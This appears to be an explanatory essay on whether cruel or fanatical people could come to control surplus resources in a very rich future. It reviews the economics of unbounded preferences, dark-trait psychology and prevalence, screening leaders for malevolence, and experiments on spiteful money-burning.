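# Malevolent, sadistic and fanatical actors with unbounded demand for resources

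## Why might cruel or fanatical people be among those who want the most resources?

A civilization that survives the next few centuries could become far richer than any in history. Philosophers, economists and psychologists who write about the long-term future have asked who would control that wealth and how they would use it. Some of their work concerns people with unlimited demand for resources who want others to suffer, or who think their cause justifies any amount of suffering. Today such people compete for resources with everyone else. In a very rich world, much of that competition might end because most people would already have what they wanted, and the few who still wanted more could end up with much of what was left.

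The literature is young and small. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) covers the psychological side of the problem, explaining which personality traits are dangerous in powerful people and why. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem below the organisation's top priorities and mentions very little existing work on it. The economic side, which explains why demand for resources matters at all, comes mainly from writing about how good the future could be.

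Most resources lie beyond Earth. The Milky Way alone has more than a hundred billion stars, and a civilization that sets out early enough could in principle reach billions of other galaxies.

### Wishes that fill up and wishes that do not

Economists say a good has diminishing marginal utility when each additional unit adds less benefit than the one before. A second coat is worth less to its owner than the first, and a tenth is worth very little. Countries show a similar pattern. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites work by Daniel O'Neill, Andrew Fanning and colleagues, who found that the benefits of material resources follow a roughly logarithmic curve and that wealthy nations are often past its turning point. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of benefit, so going from one million to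 two million adds only as much as going from half a million to one million.

A preference is satiable if more resources soon stop helping to fulfill it. The standard example is the desire for personal comfort. A preference is linear if twice the resources is always twice as good, and "unbounded demand" means a preference that is linear or close to it. One person can easily have both satiable and linear preferences.

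Suppose a woman wants both comfort and as many monuments to herself as possible. Spending x units a year on comfort is worth 100 times the natural logarithm of x to her, and each unit spent on monuments is worth 1. An extra unit spent on comfort is then worth 100/x, which is more than 1 until x reaches 100. So each year she spends her first 100 units on comfort and everything beyond that on monuments.

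| Yearly budget | Spending on comfort | Spending on monuments | Share for monuments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 | 99.99% |

Her character is the same in every row and only her budget changes, but with a budget of a million she looks fanatical about monuments.

If her wish for monuments were a hundred times weaker, so that each unit was worth 0.01, she would keep buying comfort until she was spending 10,000 a year on it. She would put 99% of a budget of a million into monuments, but with a budget of 1,000 she would build none, and an observer would have no reason to suspect that she cared about them. A weak linear wish therefore affects spending only when the budget is large, which makes it hard to predict the behaviour of the very rich from the behaviour of people today. However, if she had a second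 linear wish that gave her more value per unit, she would spend the whole surplus on that and nothing on monuments. A faint cruel wish would likewise matter only in someone who had no stronger unbounded wish to spend on.

### Where the surplus would go

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply this reasoning to civilization as a whole in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect automation to make the people who steer society millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. Nearly all resources would then be surplus, meaning left over once satiable people have what they want.

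The essay begins with a hopeful version of the argument, in which most people have both selfish and altruistic wishes. Selfish wishes are usually satisfied quickly, while the wish to do good is satisfied slowly or never, since there is nearly always someone else to help. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, writes the combination as U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is selfish goods, y is altruistic goods, and the slope of f keeps falling. This has the same form as the monument example, with charity in place of monuments. A very wealthy person with even a weak preference for doing good would then spend almost their whole budget on it.

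Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to the preferences with the most slowly diminishing returns, but they do not think those preferences have to be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of himself, or collect galaxies. Someone who wants more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival will keep wanting more as long as the rival keeps building. People can also hold ideological aims that grow without limit and that they would never revise in response to moral argument. The mathematics applies to anything people might want more of, including the punishment of heretics.

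No one knows how far altruists would be outnumbered. One guess, from the Forethought essay, is that altruists may be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear wishes as among people in general. If one person in a hundred is an altruist of the relevant kind, nine-tenths of the people with linear wishes would still want something else.

The essay also estimates how much the very rich give away now. Billionaires owned about $16 trillion in 2025. At a real return of 5%, that yields $800 billion a year without reducing the principal, and they give away around $50 billion, or about 6% of the yield. MacAskill derives the giving figure from an estimated $190 billion that everyone with more than $30 million gave in 2022, assigning billionaires a quarter of it because they hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. But he notes that billionaires reinvest most of their income, so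 giving may be 20–50% of what they spend.

This evidence is weak, as Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge. Billionaires who reinvest their money have not yet spent it on any final purpose, and may still leave it to a foundation. The argument also concerns fortunes on the scale of star systems, far larger than any billionaire's. The figures do count against the idea that wealth reliably turns people into philanthropists, but they don't measure how much the rich would spend on cruelty.

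Paul Christiano argues more optimistically in *Why might the future be good* (2013) that patient people will come to dominate, because patient investors accumulate more and people who care about the distant future may have more children and use political influence to shape it. After a thousand years of this, he expects narrow concern for one's own near future to have lost most of its influence, leaving people's long-range preferences, which he believes are mostly altruistic. He concedes that his impression of those preferences comes largely from academics and intellectuals. That limitation matters because patience is compatible with almost any goal, including Hitler's thousand-year Reich. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critical reply to Christiano, concludes that too many unknown factors interact for anyone to put a precise probability on a good future, and the same seems true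 of the narrower question of who will inherit the surplus.

### Malevolence, spite, sadism and fanaticism

Malevolence is a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, the well-being of others. Althaus and Baumann describe it through four related traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration. Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating others for gain, and often comes with an obsession with power or wealth. Psychopathy combines callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and sadism is taking pleasure in the suffering of others. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the rest. All four traits lie on a continuum. Many people enjoy seeing a politician they dislike suffer a harmless mishap, for example, but very few would enjoy watching torture. Althaus and Baumann call only people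 near the high end "malevolent".

Spite is willingness to give something up to make someone else worse off. It overlaps with sadism but is not the same. A man who pays ten pounds to destroy fifty of his neighbour's is spiteful, even if he takes no pleasure in his neighbour's distress and only wants to stay ahead. A sadist may enjoy cruelty when it is free but refuse to pay for it. The difference matters for resources because only people who will spend them to cause harm add to the demand for harm.

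Ideological fanaticism comes more from conviction than from temperament. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines it as the combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. Many fanatics have no unusual dark traits and commit atrocities out of sincere moral belief. Some are also retributivists, who believe that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself.

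An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Three kinds of actor could cause such suffering, and different remedies work against each.

Indifferent actors cause harm as a side effect. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, according to the Forethought essay, and hardly anyone who eats them wants a chicken to suffer. Most buyers would take the same meat from a painless source at the same price. Better technology can therefore remove this kind of harm, but it can also cause it in new ways, for instance if it turns out to be profitable to make digital minds (which run on computers and may be able to suffer) work in miserable conditions.

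A cruel actor wants harm for its own sake, so a more efficient way of getting everything else he wants does not reduce the harm and may leave him with more resources to inflict it.

Fanatical actors think the harm they do is right, either as deserved punishment or as necessary for utopia. They may take no pleasure in it, and may give up their own comfort or lives for their cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes malevolent people, by contrast, as generally self-centred. The types overlap in practice, and a sadist can lead a fanatical movement.

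The same essay argues that deliberate harm will matter more as technology advances. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen steeply since 1800, and in a civilization with enough control over nature, most remaining suffering would be what powerful people chose to inflict or permit. This is plausible for disease and famine, but less clear for the harms caused by indifferent actors, such as factory farming, which have so far grown with technology.

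The essay suggests that selfish people would mostly be content with "a galaxy or two" and wouldn't care about uncolonised galaxies far away. People with moral aims want more. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible sees every unused star as a waste, and a fanatic who wants the whole universe to conform to his creed would also want all of it. The case for unbounded demand is therefore stronger for fanatics than for sadists. If cruelty is a private pleasure, a sadist might eventually have enough of it, as people do with other pleasures. But the craving for power and admiration that goes with narcissism and Machiavellianism is competitive, so it could lead a cruel person to amass resources for reasons that have little to do with cruelty, though he might still use them cruelly.

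*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* offers a general reason for hope, pointing out that future agents will probably care about things people now value or are neutral towards, and that it would be odd if they valued exactly what people now disvalue. MacAskill likewise expects creating bad things to be less common than failing to create good ones. This reasoning applies better to goals picked at random, very few of which would involve suffering, than to human motives, because spite, sadism and retribution by definition aim at somebody's loss or pain.

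### What would have to be true

The worry about surplus resources depends on five conditions, any of which could fail, so all five are less likely to hold together than any one is alone. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, all five would hold about 3% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and some of the conditions are much more doubtful than others.

One condition is that cruel or fanatical people exist and that some of them have wealth or influence when the surplus is divided. Judging by history, this is the most likely of the five conditions to hold, unless later generations differ greatly from earlier ones.

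For cruel or fanatical people to be among those who want the most resources, their desires, and the cruel or fanatical ones in particular, must grow with the resources available. A tyrant who wants only one palace and one dungeon makes his prisoners suffer terribly, but he has no use for the resources of a galaxy.

Cruel or fanatical people must obtain a share of resources, which they could do by conquest, by claiming resources early, or simply by buying them from people who already have as much as they want. The cruel share is the fraction of all resources held by people who would use them to cause suffering, and estimates of its size vary with the rules for claiming resources.

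Cruel people who controlled even one per cent of the reachable universe could cause more suffering than has occurred in all of history, because that share contains an enormous amount of matter and energy. It is uncertain whether they would use most of it that way.

Cruel or fanatical people could use surplus resources as they wished only if nobody stopped them. Most people, whose demand for resources is limited, would have little need of the surplus themselves, but they might still care what happened in it. They could try to outlaw cruelty, pay others to refrain from it, or prevent it by force.

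## How common are malevolent traits, and do people who have them reach power?

Whether cruel people exist and gain influence is easier to study than most of the other conditions behind the worry about surplus resources. Psychologists have given questionnaires about dark traits to tens of thousands of people, and a few have followed students into their careers to see who gained power. They know much more about students and office workers than about heads of state, because heads of state seldom take personality tests.

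### Measuring dark traits

Most of this research relies on what people report about themselves. The Short Dark Triad, a common questionnaire, asks people to rate their agreement from 1 to 5 with nine statements each for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. "It's not wise to tell your secrets" counts towards Machiavellianism, and "People who mess with me always regret it" counts towards psychopathy. A person's score on a trait is the average of the nine answers. One answer means little by itself, since plenty of harmless people keep secrets. Sadism needs its own questionnaire. *Beyond good and evil* (Skvarc, Patafio and colleagues, 2026) used one with ten items, including "People would enjoy hurting others if they gave it a go".

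Clinicians and prison researchers often use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) instead. Half of it covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other half covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are probably cruel and manipulative but not impulsive, since they can plan and control themselves. Such people could easily score lower than a reckless petty criminal. They also have no reason to see a therapist and may never go to prison, where researchers find many of the psychopaths they study.

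Muris, Merckelbach and colleagues pooled the research on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy in *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017). They found that the three traits overlap substantially, are somewhat more common in men, and are associated with various bad social outcomes. But they doubted that the traits are distinct enough to treat as three, and thought the usual questionnaires were too simple to capture the malevolent side of personality. Most studies had relied on self-reports collected at a single point in time, so Muris and colleagues recommended also asking people who know the subjects and following subjects over time.

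### The dark factor

Because the dark traits tend to occur together, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that all the traits share a core, which they called the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They define it as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. They tested the idea on nine traits, including Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy, sadism, spitefulness, egoism and moral disengagement, which the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* describes as a style of thinking that lets people behave unethically without distress.

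To extract D, the researchers used a bifactor model. The model treats each answer as a sum of three parts:

answer = a × D + b × (the specific trait) + noise

The weights a and b differ from item to item, and D and the specific traits are defined to be uncorrelated with one another. If everything is in standard units, the predicted correlation between two items from different traits is the product of their weights on D. An item about sadism with a weight of 0.6 and an item about entitlement with a weight of 0.5 should correlate at 0.30. Two sadism items will usually correlate more strongly than their weights on D predict, and in the model this extra correlation comes from sadism itself. A computer searches for the weights that best reproduce the whole table of correlations. The resulting weights on D are not near zero, as they would be if the traits had nothing in common.

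A good fit does not prove that D is a single thing in the mind, since several separate causes that tend to occur together could produce the same correlations. D also groups together people who hardly notice the harm they do, people who notice and don't care, and people who enjoy it. Only those who enjoy it would spend surplus resources on causing suffering for its own sake.

Some psychologists think D is a new name for an old trait. Vize and colleagues argued in 2020 that it is equivalent to low agreeableness. Agreeableness is one of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and people low in it are cold, quarrelsome and selfish. HEXACO, a rival scheme with six dimensions, has a separate one for honesty and humility. Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019) mention a criticism from Hodson and colleagues that what the dark triad traits share has little meaning beyond low honesty-humility.

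Moshagen and colleagues combined five agreeableness questionnaires and found that the combined score shared only about 40% of its variance with D. Vize and colleagues replied that those questionnaires missed modesty and straightforwardness. Using a broader set of 104 items, they found a considerably larger overlap, and D no longer helped predict aggression or crime once they accounted for scores on the broader set.

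In *Testing the equivalence of the aversive core of personality and a blend …*, Horsten, Thielmann and colleagues (2024) gave 1,156 people in Germany the same 104 items and a 70-item measure of D. About two weeks later, 940 of them also answered questions on topics including selfishness, exploiting others, ruthless views of the world and sociability. D and the broad set shared 35% of their variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.59 in size. D covered more of the harm people do to others and the beliefs they use to excuse it, while the broad set covered slightly more warmth and sociability. The researchers also objected that a blend of so many traits is no longer agreeableness, because it correlates at 0.57 with conscientiousness, which should be nearly independent of agreeableness.

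The team registered its predictions in advance, which counts in its favour. However, it includes all three of D's inventors, and it chose outcomes on which it expected the two measures to differ. D and low agreeableness could differ on those outcomes and still be interchangeable for many practical purposes. The disagreement matters here because the best study of who gains power measured disagreeableness. That study applies directly to malevolent people if D is low agreeableness, but if D is something more, the study leaves out part of it, including spite.

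### Where to draw the line

The number of people who count as psychopaths, or as high in any other dark trait, depends on the chosen cut-off, because these traits vary continuously. If a trait follows a bell curve, about 6.7% of people are more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, 2.3% are more than 2 above, and 0.6% are more than 2.5 above. Raising the cut-off from 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations therefore reduces the count by a factor of about eleven.

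*What is malevolence?*, a later essay co-written by Althaus, collects estimates that vary in this way. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 Western samples totalling 11,497 adults. The rate of psychopathy was 4.5% across all instruments (uncertainty range 1.6–7.9%) but only 1.2% on the PCL-R (0–3.7%), which critics say puts too much weight on criminal behaviour.

The figures for narcissistic personality disorder differ even more, although they come from the same survey of 43,093 American adults. Trull and colleagues got 6.2% by requiring five of nine symptoms, at least one of which had to cause distress or trouble in the person's social or working life. A stricter rule, which counts only the symptoms that themselves cause distress or impairment, gives 1.0%. Neither rule counts narcissists who are happy with themselves and successful at work.

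| Who counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all instruments | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, PCL-R only | 1.2% |
| Narcissistic disorder, at least one symptom causes trouble | 6.2% |
| Narcissistic disorder, every counted symptom causes trouble | 1.0% |
| Average of 4 out of 5 or more on D | about 3% |

The last row comes from a public website where more than two million people have taken a D questionnaire. Someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one would average 4. The website's visitors aren't a random sample of humanity, and the data don't show a natural boundary at 4.

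Skvarc and colleagues measured three dark traits and three benevolent ones, such as faith in humanity, in 2,332 Australian adults. They then used a computer to group people with similar patterns of answers, without setting the boundaries in advance. The best solution had three groups: 20.7% of people were mostly benevolent, 70.6% were in between, and 8.7% were mostly malevolent. An earlier study by Neumann and colleagues had found the same three profiles. The Australian sample was two-thirds women, and the team recruited it through a university and social media, so the 8.7% is a poor guide to other populations. That group is also malevolent only relative to the rest of the sample, and most of its members are probably nowhere near as extreme as the people Althaus and Baumann have in mind. Grandiose narcissism, the self-confident kind, hardly differed between the groups.

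In a dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, 16.7% agreed with the single statement that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. *What is malevolence?* treats the first figure as a sign that a worrying minority have sadistic preferences, and argues that people are more likely to hide such wishes than to invent them.

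That conclusion is premature, because the statement mentions only "some people", and a respondent may have been thinking of a war criminal or her own abuser. Agreeing with it measures vengefulness at least as much as a taste for suffering in general. Ticking a box about hell also requires no sacrifice, so psychologists have had to run experiments to find out what people will actually give up to hurt someone. In a long-running German survey, about 12% of people said in 2021 that they take revenge for a serious wrong. That is a milder claim than the one about hell, yet a smaller share of people agreed with it.

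These figures don't show how many people would want to fill a galaxy with misery, because no questionnaire includes that question. But the world has about eight billion people, so even a trait found in one person in a thousand would be shared by eight million. There are enough cruel people for some to gain power by chance alone. How many do depends on whether the routes to power favour them or hold them back.

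### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann argue, mainly from history, that malevolent people often rise to power. Stalin turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions for torture and made victims' loved ones watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture and imitated the victims' movements. After the failed plot to kill him in 1944, Hitler had the conspirators hanged with piano wire and filmed, and his minister Albert Speer said that Hitler watched the film again and again. All three built cults around themselves. Althaus and Baumann also cite Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Ceaușescu and several other dictators.

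Diagnosing these men from historical accounts is unreliable. No psychologist examined them, and the stories come from enemies, victims and former colleagues, some of whom, like Speer, had good reason to distance themselves from the dictator. Althaus and Baumann admit this uncertainty and note that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. If so, this bias explains some of the apparent link between dark traits and atrocity. The list also cannot show whether malevolent people have an advantage in gaining power, because nobody has counted the equally cruel men who tried and failed, or the kinder ones who succeeded.

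Some people who met the dictators also misjudged them. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin, and Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann take these cases as evidence that dangerous people are hard to recognise, though they note that the statesmen may have said such things for diplomatic reasons. The same difficulty should make one wary of confident judgements that someone is dangerous.

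Personality is also only part of the explanation for the atrocities. Political collapse and extremist ideology help bring dictators to power, and Althaus and Baumann grant that ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than leaders' personalities have. But they argue that leaders with similar powers and ideologies have behaved very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm, and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who began with autocratic power, adopted comparatively good policies. These examples support the view that a cruel autocrat is worse than a kind one, but they are weak evidence of how often autocrats are cruel. If anything, they show that a gentler leader can take over a dictatorship.

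### Following people to the top

To test whether nasty people have an advantage in gaining power, researchers need to measure personality before anyone has power. Otherwise they can't tell whether nastiness helped people gain power or was brought out by it. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this twice in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. They used personality tests that students had completed at American universities, then followed up with the same people in 2018, about 14 years later on average.

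In one study, 457 former students reported their rank, their influence over decisions and their control over subordinates. The other study had 214 different participants, whose colleagues also rated them. The table gives the standardised effect of each trait, which is how many standard deviations power rises when the trait rises by one standard deviation.

| Trait as a student | Effect on later power, 457 people | Effect on later power, 214 people |
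|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Disagreeableness | 0.045 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.020 (−0.12 to 0.15) |

Outgoing students gained more power, and disagreeable students did about as well as anyone else. This held for both men and women, in large and small organisations, and even in workplaces with a combative culture. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones.

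The second study suggests why. Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues more, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which went with having less. Anderson and colleagues estimated that each standard deviation of disagreeableness raised people's power by 0.11 standard deviations through intimidation and lowered it by 0.16 through lack of generosity. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the two effects roughly cancelled.

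This is the strongest evidence against the idea that malevolence helps people rise, but we can infer little from it about extreme cases. If 3% of people are highly malevolent, the larger study would have included about 14 of them, too few to show how such people fare. The former students were also only about 38 on average, and they worked in American organisations that had personnel departments and were subject to functioning courts. Anderson said the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, though he expected disagreeable politicians to have trouble keeping allies too (Medical Xpress, 2020).

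The top of the larger study's range, 0.14, is a useful upper estimate. If it is treated as a correlation, and both malevolence and power follow bell curves, the most malevolent 3% of people would hold about 6% of the most powerful 1% of positions. With the central estimate of 0.045, they would hold about 4%. Either way, nearly all powerful people would have fairly ordinary levels of malevolence.

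If malevolent traits had no effect on who reaches power, that would not be very reassuring, because it would mean that organisations do nothing to keep cruel people out. A trait found in 3% of people would then turn up in about six of the world's roughly 200 heads of government.

Some other studies do find more dark traits among leaders. In the samples that Sanz-García and colleagues pooled, 12.9% of people in certain professional groups, such as managers and executives, counted as psychopaths, nearly three times the rate in the general population. A German study that followed 1,526 people found a weak positive link between narcissism and supervising others at work. Maier and colleagues gave a six-item measure of D to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. *What is malevolence?* cites all three as reasons to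 expect more malevolence among the powerful.

The result for German politicians could matter a lot, because a modest shift in a group's average greatly changes the share of people with extreme scores. On a bell curve, raising the average by half a standard deviation increases the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original average from 2.3% to 6.7%. But the comparison is with students, who are younger than the candidates and differ from them in many other ways, and the scores came from separate studies. Candidates also have not yet won office. The figure for managers may reflect people becoming colder after they are promoted, a problem that Anderson and colleagues designed their study to avoid.

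Althaus and Baumann cite Nai and Toros (2020), in which experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies significantly higher on the dark triad than the average politician. Many of those politicians had won majorities, so voters either didn't notice the traits or didn't mind them. Althaus and Baumann warn that the experts may be biased. An expert who dislikes strongmen could easily see narcissism in behaviour that he would call confidence in someone else. Autocratic conduct was also part of what the experts were judging, so some correlation is almost guaranteed.

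Still, a one-party state or a revolution probably rewards different people than an American company does. Someone unwilling to betray a friend or order a killing will not last long where rivals do both. Anderson and colleagues' findings depend on generosity being useful, and it may be much less useful where a leader can have his critics shot. *What is malevolence?* suggests that in a country like North Korea, selection for malevolent people may be so strong that their share of the population hardly matters. That is plausible, but it is inferred from how such regimes work, and no one has measured it.

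### Screening candidates for power

Althaus and Baumann propose developing tests for malevolence that people cannot cheat, and using them to screen candidates for positions such as head of government or chief executive. An ordinary questionnaire wouldn't work, because a clever candidate can lie. They suggest asking former colleagues and friends, though a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. They also suggest brain scans that look for pleasure, or the absence of distress, when someone sees another person in pain. No such test exists yet, and researchers would have to develop it on diagnosed psychopaths, who are unlike the ones who have never been caught.

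Althaus and Baumann think that public results from a trusted test for malevolence would turn private suspicion into common knowledge, so that opponents could act on it together. Many people suspected that Hitler and Stalin were malevolent, but anyone who said so could be punished or dismissed as a slanderer. Althaus and Baumann compare the test to the background checks for a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators interview former spouses and neighbours and sometimes use polygraphs. People accept these checks for sensitive jobs, although they would resent them for ordinary ones.

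Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that any real test would make mistakes. When a trait is rare, the number of mistakes can be surprisingly large. Suppose 10,000 people want to enter politics and 1% of them are highly malevolent. Suppose also that a test correctly classifies 90% of the malevolent people and 90% of everyone else, which is a generous assumption for a personality test. The test would flag 90 of the 100 malevolent candidates, but also 990 of the 9,900 others. Only about 8% of the 1,080 people flagged would be malevolent.

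In general, if p is the share of people with the trait, s the share of those people whom the test catches, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged person really has the trait is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). With s at 90% and f at 10%, the results for 10,000 candidates are:

| Share who are malevolent | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person is malevolent |
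|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 3% | 270 | 970 | 22% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more malevolent people. If 1% of 10,000 people were malevolent and the test wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag 99 harmless people and 90 malevolent ones, so almost half of those flagged would be malevolent. Catching every malevolent person while still wrongly flagging the original 10% of harmless people would barely help, because the test would flag 990 harmless people and 100 malevolent ones.

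A test with so many false alarms could still be worth using, depending on what happens to those who fail. In the original example, only 10 of the 8,920 people who pass are malevolent, so screening cuts their share from 1% to about 0.1%. A party might accept losing a tenth of its decent candidates to achieve that, if it has plenty of other good ones and failing only means missing out on one particular job. It would be indefensible to publish the names of the 1,080 people who fail and call them psychopaths. Screening therefore makes more sense for a few very powerful posts than as a general test of fitness for public life.

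The calculation also assumes that the test works equally well on all malevolent people, but the ones who matter most are the best at hiding their traits. If the test caught only 20 of the 100, the other 80 would make up 0.9% of those who passed, almost the same share as before the test. The 990 innocent people would have lost their chance with almost no benefit, and the 80 could cite their results as evidence of good character.

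Althaus and Baumann worry that a regime could also abuse the tests by falsely branding its opponents as psychopaths. The regime might not need to falsify results, since a test run honestly would flag about a tenth of its harmless opponents and it could publicise only those results. Althaus and Baumann also raise the objection that such testing means judging people for traits they did not choose instead of for what they have done.

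Choosing officials by lottery, or a king by birth, doesn't require anyone to identify malevolent people. Althaus and Baumann point out that leaders chosen this way are exactly as likely to be malevolent as the general population. That is better than a contest the ruthless tend to win, but worse than a selection process that can identify them. They also think democracy, checks and balances and the separation of powers are among the most promising protections. Many countries already use most of these, and they limit what a cruel leader can do even if nobody recognised him in time.

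## What do experiments show about spite and sadism?

Since the late 1990s, economists have paid people to play games in which they can destroy one another's money. These games can show what people would give up to hurt someone, which questionnaires can't. The destroyer gains no money and often has to pay, so a player who cared only about his own earnings would have no reason to destroy anyone else's.

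*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. People destroyed other players' money in about 30% of the decisions where they had the chance. But the rate ranged from 14% in games about cooperation to 60% in games about feuds, so the average is a poor measure of how many people simply want to hurt others. Players may also act out of envy, fear, revenge or boredom, and experimenters have tried to remove these motives one at a time.

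### Envy and unfairness

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) introduced the money-burning game. At Warwick University in 1998, 116 people, mostly students, played in groups of four. They first placed bets over ten rounds. The two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet received extra money, and everyone knew it. After the betting and the gifts, these two had about £11 each on average and the other two about £6. Each player could then pay to secretly destroy other players' money, at a price that varied between sessions from 2p to 25p per pound destroyed.

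Of these players, 62.5% burned someone's money, and the average player lost nearly half of their money. Some may have misunderstood the game. Among players who seemed to understand the rules, 67% burned money when they had only written instructions, compared with 58% when the experimenters also explained aloud that burning could not earn them anything. Confusion explains only a little of the burning. Another flaw was that the experimenters reset negative balances to zero, so burning was free for anyone who expected to lose everything. More than a quarter of the burners ended up with nothing, but they had burned only slightly more than the other burners.

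The choice of victims suggests that players were motivated by envy and a sense of unfairness. Most burned the richest of the other three at least as much as the second richest, and the second richest at least as much as the poorest. The poorer players targeted undeserved gifts in particular, and burned roughly an extra pound for each extra pound of gift. None of the poorer burners treated the other poor player as harshly as they treated the rich ones. People with this motive want to correct an unfair result, so they would have no reason to create new victims once it was corrected.

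The richer players burned money too. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that many of them expected the poorer players to attack and were retaliating in advance.

### Destruction when nobody is ahead

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to design a game without unfairness. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to rate magazine advertisements. After each round, a student could, for free, destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings. Partners had the same expected earnings and stayed together for eight or ten rounds. In the open version, the victim could see exactly what the partner had done. In the hidden version, the victim could also lose up to €1.60 at random, and so usually couldn't tell how much of the loss the partner had caused.

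Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Students who had earned little did not destroy more than others, which counts against envy as the motive. They also did not destroy more after heavy losses, which counts against revenge. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that people take pleasure in being nasty.

They reached that conclusion by elimination, using only 20 pairs of students, and did not measure pleasure. They acknowledged that some students may have destroyed money to be better off than their partners, or because they expected their partners to destroy money too.

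In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), players could pay to destroy another player's money, and each unit they spent destroyed five. They played only once, so nobody could take revenge for an earlier round. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such games, reports that 10% of players destroyed the money when it was clear who was responsible, compared with 25.8% when chance might have destroyed it anyway.

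Abbink and Herrmann also asked players what they expected the other player to do. In the hidden version, 56.3% of the destroyers said they expected him to destroy their money, which leaves about 11% of all players who destroyed money without expecting an attack. In the open version, the equivalent figure is less than 2%. These figures depend on players reporting their expectations honestly, and someone who has just destroyed a stranger's money has a motive to say that he expected the same treatment.

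### Games in which only one side can strike

Letting only one player do damage is a better way to rule out fear as a motive. Jeon and Mago describe several such games, with conflicting results.

In a game by Abbink and de Haan (2014), players earned money over several rounds and could pay to "deactivate" their partner, which wiped out the partner's earnings and prevented retaliation. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could do this and zero when only one could. Simunovic and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in a one-round game. About half of their players attacked when both sides could, but only 4% did when the other side was helpless. When the experimenters offered a way to defend oneself, most of those who had chosen to attack chose that instead.

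Two other teams found more destruction by players who had nothing to fear. In a game by Kessler and colleagues (2012), 15.5% of players chose to destroy when only they had the power to do so. In a study by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), about 11% of Americans playing online reduced the income of a stranger they knew nothing about, at no cost to themselves.

Fear therefore seems to cause much of the destruction in games where both sides can strike. Without that fear, between 0% and 15% of people destroy money, depending on the game. This is good news for a future in which people feel safe from each other, but it also suggests that people without malice could cause a lot of harm if they distrusted their neighbours.

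The largest experiments also find low rates of destructive behaviour among people deciding alone. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, in *Nastiness in Groups*, tested more than 10,000 people, including nationally representative samples of adults, in games where causing harm was costly. According to Jeon and Mago, the rate of destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided in a group, where no single person could be blamed. It fell again when group members had to justify their choice to each other. Governments and political movements also spread responsibility among many people, so individual behaviour in a laboratory may understate what people would agree to as members of an organisation.

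### Boredom, secrecy and the wish to please

In the simplest games, a player can destroy money or do nothing, and some people may destroy it out of boredom. Jeon and Mago cite a study by Müller and colleagues in which destruction fell when players had something else to do.

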